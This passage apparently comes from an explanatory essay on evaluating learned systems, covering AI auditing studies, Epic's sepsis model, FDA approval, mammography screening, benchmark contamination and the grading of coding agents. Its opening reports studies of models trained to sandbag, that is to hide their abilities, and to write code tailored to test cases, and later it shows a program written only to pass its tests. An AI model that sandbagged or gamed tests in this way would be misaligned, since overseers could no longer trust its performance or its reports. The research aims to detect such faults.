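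Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent did not use it. One planted behaviour was writing code tailored to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool pushed the models towards honesty, but they then often reported faults they did not have. With this tool, the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

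Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so its results can't show how often auditors flag harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as well as faulty ones. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities in some tests. The other three performed normally, but some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the faulty models by prompting them and reading their internal signals. It classified one of the five correctly, missing a faulty model and flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it got two right, the same number it would have got by calling all five faulty.

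Taylor and colleagues caution that results from one team and so few models are not enough to estimate a detection rate. They also think accidental faults may be easier to find than ones an opponent has trained into a model.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Other planted faults seem unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that this training leaves a mark on the model's internal activity, even on unrelated text. They ran 33 such models and the originals on random web text and compared their internal activity over the first few words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was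 more than twice as good at identifying the topic of the extra training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the mark.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. How easily their tools found the quirks still varied widely between methods. Quirks they worked into a model's normal training were usually among the hardest to find.

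Quirks were also hard to find when a model had learned them from another model's answers. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 per cent in directly trained ones. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy from the baking study, made no consistent difference. The detection rate for one type of planted fault may therefore greatly overstate or understate the rate for another.

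Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied naturally occurring faults instead of planted ones. Their program searched a model's answers to real users for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

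The researchers then gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour of the model under investigation. Three tools for reading internal activity had all helped to find planted faults, but they did not improve these predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. This held for two models under investigation and three families of models making the predictions.

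Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. A planted quirk often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the investigator needs to know whether the behaviour depends on it. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool reported the connection between them in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where a connection existed.

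Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator who can edit the prompt does not need these tools. Developers need them most where no clean edit is possible, for instance to find out whether a model classified a situation as a test without its output showing this. The tools failed on questions that can be settled by editing the prompt, which is a reason to be cautious about their answers when no such check is available.

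## What happened after approval: learned systems in use

Once a system is in use, researchers can compare its answers with what happened to real people. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Much of its apparent accuracy came from predictions it made after doctors had begun to act.

### A sepsis warning that lagged behind the doctors

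Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 or 20 minutes it uses each patient's record to compute a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen. The first version was a logistic regression, a simple learned system that adds up weighted items from the record.

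Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined about 38,500 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

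Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67 per cent of cases, would have missed more. The AUC covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have improved it. Epic's better argument, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

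Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. Epic's figures may differ partly because of how it defined sepsis. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill.

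*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the model predicts sepsis before clinicians act on their own suspicion. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a sign of poor circulation) as signs of suspicion. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

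| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Five per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients.

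An invented example explains how a model can score well and still be of little help. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 45 of them and in 95 of the other 950, and order a blood culture for everyone they suspect. A model that gives a high score to anyone with a blood culture on order, and a low score to everyone else, gets

AUC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

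That would be an excellent test result, even though the model flags only patients whose doctors already suspect the illness and misses all five whose doctors overlooked it. Clever Hans similarly got his answers from people who already knew them. Epic's model had antibiotics among its inputs, so its predictions could directly reflect the doctors' suspicion.

This shortcut explains only part of the fall to 0.47. Early in a stay, the record contains less information for any model to use. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this comparison, more than half of Epic's drop would have happened without the shortcut. The scoring may also have understated the model's performance, since it used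 each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and an early cut-off leaves less time for a high score to appear. These explanations don't make the model more useful to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors suspect anything.

### The developer's reply and the second version

Epic did not dispute these figures when it replied in 2024. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis, with antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and no increase in overall antibiotic use. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, in Healthcare IT News, describes a favourable study of this kind from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland.

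These results are compatible with Kamran's. An alert can speed up a delayed order even if it gives the doctor no new information, especially if it also goes to a pharmacist. But the benefit then comes from the alert, staff and procedure together, so another hospital may not get it just by installing the software. Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

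Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and included a version of Kamran's test. The threshold at each health system was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

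| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before signs of suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better. It performed better than the first at every site, and its AUC barely fell when the researchers counted only predictions from before the clinicians' first orders. But most alerts were still false, and a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time (last row). In practice, these patients would have had no reliable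 warning.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. For over five months, the software scored every adult patient without showing the scores to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis.

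The middle figure is for the definition the model was trained on, and it overstates the model's performance in the same way as the pooled X-ray score from two hospitals did. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3 per cent of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10 per cent had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, but it did not fall when they used antibiotics or blood cultures as the cutoff.

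Even a prediction that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset time given by the definition that many sepsis models are trained on. In Wong's study, the typical warning came 2 to 10 hours before that time.

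### What approval has required

Hospitals often adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to accept many other medical systems before hospitals adopt them. More than 90 per cent of AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the evidence for the older device was weak, the evidence for the new one may be weak too.

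In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) summarise their review of the public records for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The makers of 126 devices had tested them only on previously collected data, and none of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which collects its data while the device is in use. The records for 93 devices did not show whether testing had covered more than one site. Among devices with a reported test size, the median was 300 cases.

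*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey for 1,247 devices, using a language model to read the documents. The model's answers agreed with those of human readers between 82 and 97 per cent of the time. The share of devices with a prospective test stayed near 10 per cent, while the share with tests at several sites rose from 20 to over 50 per cent. Some of that rise may reflect fuller reporting.

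Evidence that AI medical devices benefit patients is rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some that began after clearance.

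In August 2025 the FDA published final guidance on devices whose makers plan to update them after release. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance is not binding. Testing at more sites would not necessarily have exposed the sepsis shortcut, because doctors order blood cultures everywhere. Kamran and colleagues point out that other institutions had also found strong performance when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Testers also need to specify when the prediction has to be made.

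The FDA has mainly produced drafts and consultations on monitoring after release. Its broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, came out as a draft in 2025. It covers how makers should describe their monitoring plans, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing*. In October 2026, AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that the agency has no central way to track how the more than 1,600 AI devices it has authorised perform in use, and has now commissioned a system to do so.

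### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the country's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results.

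| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is a cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. The difference in interval cancers comes to about 11 women, which chance could easily explain. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more and narrowly did so, with an uncertainty range from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

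Because the trial assigned women at random, differences in patients, scanners or staff are unlikely to explain the results. Using interval cancers as the outcome also guards against the weakness of the sepsis model. They include tumours that both the software and the radiologists missed, so a system could not do well on this measure just by agreeing with the radiologists. The AI may still use some shortcut, but if so, the shortcut did not make screening worse in this programme.

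The trial tested radiologists working with AI in one country, so it does not show how the software would perform alone or in other countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in routine screening in Germany. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The study was not randomised, so differences between the groups of women could account for part of the gain.

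### What observation in use can miss

Records from everyday use can reveal that a learned system relies on a cue nobody tested for before release. Michigan's hospital had stored the sepsis scores as the software produced them, so the researchers "only had to pull the data and perform their analysis", according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). They could find the problem by comparing the times of the scores and the orders, without access to Epic's training data.

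Establishing a cause is much harder. If deaths from sepsis fall after a hospital switches on a warning, the software may be the cause, but so may the staff training that came with it, a change in the patients, or an update to another program. The warning can also alter the data used to judge it. In Wong's study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help make itself look correct. Conversely, if early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition and a useful alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoided both problems because staff never saw the scores.

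Official incident reports are a poor way to find shortcuts. By August 2025 the FDA had received 1,852 reports about AI devices. Li and colleagues used a language model to reclassify the reports for their survey of FDA documents, and found that the second most common problem was a defective component, often a faulty ultrasound probe. Staff notice a broken probe, but when software misses a tumour or a case of sepsis, they see only a normal result or no alert. Even if the illness is diagnosed later, they may have no reason to connect it with the software.

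Nuisance alarms can go unreported too. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, doctors learned to ignore the first Epic model's alerts, or hospitals turned them off. A hospital that turns off alerts has little reason to publish a study about it. When researchers do investigate, their definition of sepsis may leave out the worst failures. In Wong's data, a patient does not count as a sepsis case if the software and the doctors both missed the sepsis and the patient never received antibiotics.

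## Language models and question-and-answer tests

Epic's sepsis model only predicted sepsis, and researchers could compare its scores with what happened to patients. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and answers in text, may summarise a contract for one user and explain a blood test to the next. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it, so developers and buyers judge these models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers.

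The developer of the vehicle detector knew which photographs it had trained on, but language models train on text from across the internet, which includes popular benchmarks and sometimes their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A same-source test can detect that a system has merely memorised its training data only if the test questions were not in that data.

People also treat a benchmark score as evidence of a much broader ability. This works fairly well for human test-takers, whose abilities tend to go together. An employer who hires a mathematics graduate doesn't need to check whether the graduate can count the mugs on a table, but should check whether a language model can.

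### A familiar test and its newly written twin

GSM8K contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems, such as working out how many pages someone writes in a year. OpenAI published it in 2021, and it became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a matching test, GSM1k, to find out how far contamination had inflated the scores. People wrote all of its questions without help from language models, at a total cost of about $180,000.

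The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. These and earlier checks left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems. People shown four old questions and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new questions in 15 minutes, against 4.1 old ones. The team also tested two models from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. However, one of them, GPT-2, got fewer than 1 per cent of either set right, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference.

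The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

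Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the smaller Mistral models did worse on the new questions. The leading models of the time did about equally well on the old and new questions. Individual models' results deserve caution because they also depend on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples in front of each question, Llama's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5.

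A small drop does not prove that a model never saw the test. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the public questions and solves a share a of all other questions by its own ability. Then

public score = m + (1 − m) × a, so drop = m × (1 − a)

If a model has memorised 20 per cent of the test (m = 0.2), its score drops by 10 points if it can solve half of all new questions, but by only 1.4 points if it can solve 93 per cent. Phi-2's drop would correspond to memorising about 13 per cent of the test. The margin of error on GPT-4o's drop is about 2 points, so by this simple calculation it could have memorised up to 30 per cent of the test without the comparison showing it. That matters little to a buyer, since GPT-4o solved 93 per cent of questions it could not have seen. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that strong models do well because they have learned to solve such problems,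 whether or not the test leaked. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test away from its largest model alone.

The researchers also looked for more direct signs of memorisation. A model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. For each model they computed the average over the test questions of

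(1/c) × Σ log p(x_i | everything before x_i)

where c is the number of characters in the question. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. (The paper gives 0.36 in one place as the rank correlation and in another as its square.) Math-Shepherd had a large drop although it gave the test questions fairly low probabilities. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few of the test questions in the training data. Contamination is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by training on very similar questions, or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it.

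New questions of the same kind can reveal that a model has memorised answers, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works on school mathematics problems in general. The questions also stop being new once models have trained on them. The team kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest, after which it could leak into training data as GSM8K had.

### Answering without the question

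Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so a tester can run a partial-input control by deleting the question and leaving only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models given only the options, with a few examples in the prompt and no new training, beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models tended to do better.

One explanation is that right answers are written differently from wrong ones, perhaps because a different person or program wrote the wrong ones. A model may also work out the missing question from the options. For example, the options "Sydney", "Melbourne", "Canberra" and "Perth" suggest that the question asks for Australia's capital. Answering correctly in this way takes knowledge of geography, which may be one reason larger models do better. The score still shows that a model can pass the test without reading the question, and *Artifacts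 or Abduction* recommends reporting it beside the ordinary score as a stricter baseline.

A model's high score when it sees only the options does not show how it answers when it also sees the question. To find out, a tester has to keep the question and change the options. In 2025, Bedi and colleagues did this with medical exam questions, replacing the right option with "none of the other answers". A model that picks the most familiar-looking option should then choose a wrong one, whereas a model that works out the diagnosis should find that it is not listed. All the models they tested lost accuracy.

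Some of that loss may occur simply because the edit makes the question harder. Someone who is fairly sure of the diagnosis can choose it from a list without ruling out every alternative. Once the diagnosis is removed from the list, the same person has to be confident that all the remaining options are wrong. Doctors' scores on the edited questions would help to separate the two effects, as the researchers' own scores did for contrast sets.

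In the same year, Microsoft researchers tried a different partial-input control by removing the images from medical benchmark questions that were supposed to require them. Leading models still answered many of the questions correctly. For some questions that may be legitimate, since the patient's age and symptoms can point to the diagnosis without the scan. But a hospital could not then use the score as evidence that the model can read scans.

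### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. For example, a question about Sophie's 62 toys becomes one about another child with a different number of toys, solved by the same steps. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added clause that should not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

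| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on questions with new names and numbers than on the original questions. The researchers saw this as a hint of contamination and proposed that language models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The idea attracted much attention, but the evidence from the second column is weak.

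There were only 100 original questions, so Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the drop to 82.1 is within that margin. The researchers had used a statistical test that treats the score on the original questions as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in both scores. They found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found some evidence, though not strong, of a general decline.

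Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers were larger. In the one template the paper shows in full, the original has 62 toys and the new versions have between 100 and 500. Small models make more mistakes when they add larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall. Zhang's group had avoided this problem by discarding questions whose answers were too large.

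In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but write that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main point. That is hard to accept, because the main point includes a claim that performance drops.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for which original question each new question came from. Performance changed significantly in eight models, where chance alone would produce about one. In four of the eight, the effect disappeared after allowing for the size of the numbers in the questions. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the only explanation the researchers could find was patterns learned from the training data. The original suspicion therefore probably holds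 for a few models but not in general. All 20 models were small and are now old, so the result provides little evidence either way about models of 2026.

### Clauses that should not matter

Adding irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and that finding holds up despite the statistical criticism. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse when questions included these clauses. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The right answer counts all the kiwis, but several models subtracted the five smaller ones.

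A person might also hesitate over the small kiwis, because people don't usually mention details that make no difference. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses had never been published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. On the full set, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. Another model, GPT-5.5, then selected the 117 clauses that it judged truly irrelevant, such as a discount for orders larger than the one in the question. On these, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

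Many of the discarded clauses do look ambiguous. If three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", the total should arguably change. But using a language model to pick out the irrelevant clauses may be circular, because a clause that misleads language models in general is likely to mislead that one too and so be discarded. A second model sorted the clauses quite differently, keeping 36 per cent instead of 12, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This reduces the concern, but labels from people would be more convincing.

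Ambiguity doesn't explain all the original errors. One question gave today's prices for school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 per cent off, but the question can't reasonably be read that way. The 2024 models therefore did have a weakness of this kind, though the headline figures overstated it, and the two newer models showed no sign of it in the rerun.

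### Results that could not have leaked

Language models increasingly succeed on problems where there is no answer to remember and no list of options to choose from, which suggests that their high scores do not come mainly from contamination and cues in the options. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step.

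A computer-checked proof of a new result is far stronger evidence of ability than an exam score. Nobody had proved the result before, so the training data could not contain the proof. The checker is also almost certain to reject a proof with a false step, which is the fault that matters most. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they can do this by reading the statement, without following the whole proof. A correct proof stays correct however the model found it, whereas a buyer of the vehicle detector has to care how it reached its answers, because the next photograph may be different from those in the test.

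A proof shows what a model can do at its best, possibly after many failed attempts and with help from people. A buyer who wants invoices read correctly every day needs to know how often the model succeeds, and a proof doesn't show that.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability on easy tasks. Its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its 544 questions are grouped into families of one original and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

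Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The table gives the results for the best five.

| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeats and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the model that scored 92.4 per cent was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the smaller, faster models did far worse. The least reliable of the 18 had an 80-point gap between the share of questions it answered correctly at least once and the share it answered correctly every time.

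Much of the difference between the first and last rows is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose errors fall at random, gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97^4, or about 89 per cent. The lower figure still matters to a buyer whose process breaks at the first mistake, but it does not show that the models rely on shortcuts. A shortcut should produce errors that recur whenever the cue is misleading, while random slips should come and go when the tester repeats the same question. Testers can distinguish the two by reporting results for repeats and variants separately.

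The questions are also an unrepresentative sample of easy questions. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required it to have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. A model's error rate is therefore probably lower on ordinary easy questions than on this test. But because the selection used older models, it may have missed questions that only the newest ones get wrong.

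Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This fits with the trouble vision-language models had with five-legged dogs and three-legged birds. The researchers wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them, which should limit contamination for a while.

The same models, then, can contribute to a proof that no human had found and miscount mugs. Neither result would have predicted the other.

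### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Psychologists cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language-model benchmarks and distinguishes several ways to check it. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the ability, and content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of that ability. Its scores should also agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

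GSM8K has good face validity as a test of school arithmetic but poor content validity as a test of "mathematical reasoning", since it contains no geometry or proofs. The multiple-choice medical questions have a similar gap if a hospital treats the score as a measure of clinical skill, because a doctor has to decide what to ask the patient before there are any options to choose from.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns the last two checks into numbers. There are many mathematics benchmarks, and if they all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, in which the score of model i on benchmark j is

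x_ij = λ_j × θ_i + e_ij

Here θ_i is the model's underlying ability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and e_ij is everything else, such as luck or familiarity with that benchmark's questions. If the scores and the ability are standardized and the e terms are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values. Two benchmarks with λ values of 0.9 should therefore correlate at 0.81.

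A correlation of 0.81 between two mathematics benchmarks would be encouraging. But if each also correlates at 0.81 with a reading test, the scores are no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability, and may just separate large models from small ones.

The assumption that the e terms are unrelated is also doubtful for language models. If a developer trains a model on thousands of exam-style questions, its scores may rise on several benchmarks at once. The right option can also tend to be longer than the wrong ones in more than one multiple-choice test. Benchmark scores can then agree because the same shortcut works on all the tests.

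Buyers can avoid part of this problem by testing only the task they need done. A law firm that wants contracts summarised can take a sample of its own unpublished contracts, have its lawyers mark the model's summaries, and repeat the test with a few clauses changed. The firm will learn little about how the model handles blood tests or school mathematics, but content validity is much easier to achieve for one task than for "reasoning" in general.

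## Language models whose code is graded by automatic tests

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. A computer can grade a program by running it, without a person having to read it, so AI developers use automatic tests both to compare coding agents and to train them.

### How the grading works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the best-known test of coding agents. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a description of a real problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. The agent then submits a patch, a set of edits to the code.

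OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests that grade the agent's patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass and should keep passing, which checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent sees neither set, and the task counts as solved if every test passes.

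An invented example shows how little a pass can mean. The task is to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The tests check that the function answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 2023. All three of these programs pass:

| The program answers "yes" if the year is… | Tests passed | Wrong answers for 2001–2400 |
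|---|---|---|
| divisible by 4 and, if it is a century year, by 400 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| 2000 or 2024 | 3 of 3 | 96 |

The program that only checks divisibility by 4 contains an ordinary mistake that the tests are too weak to catch. The program that lists two years is written to pass the tests rather than to do the task. A test for 2100 would catch the ordinary mistake but not the list, which correctly answers "no" for that year. A test for 2028 would catch only the list.

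An agent can also pass the tests by reproducing the developers' own fix from memory, if that fix was in its training data. The project can safely use such a patch because the code is right. But a company choosing an agent learns little from the pass about how the agent will handle a problem nobody has solved.

### Accepted patches that were wrong

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 candidates. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate, mainly to remove tasks that were unfair to the models, such as those whose tests rejected correct fixes. The reviewers were not looking for tests that were too lenient.

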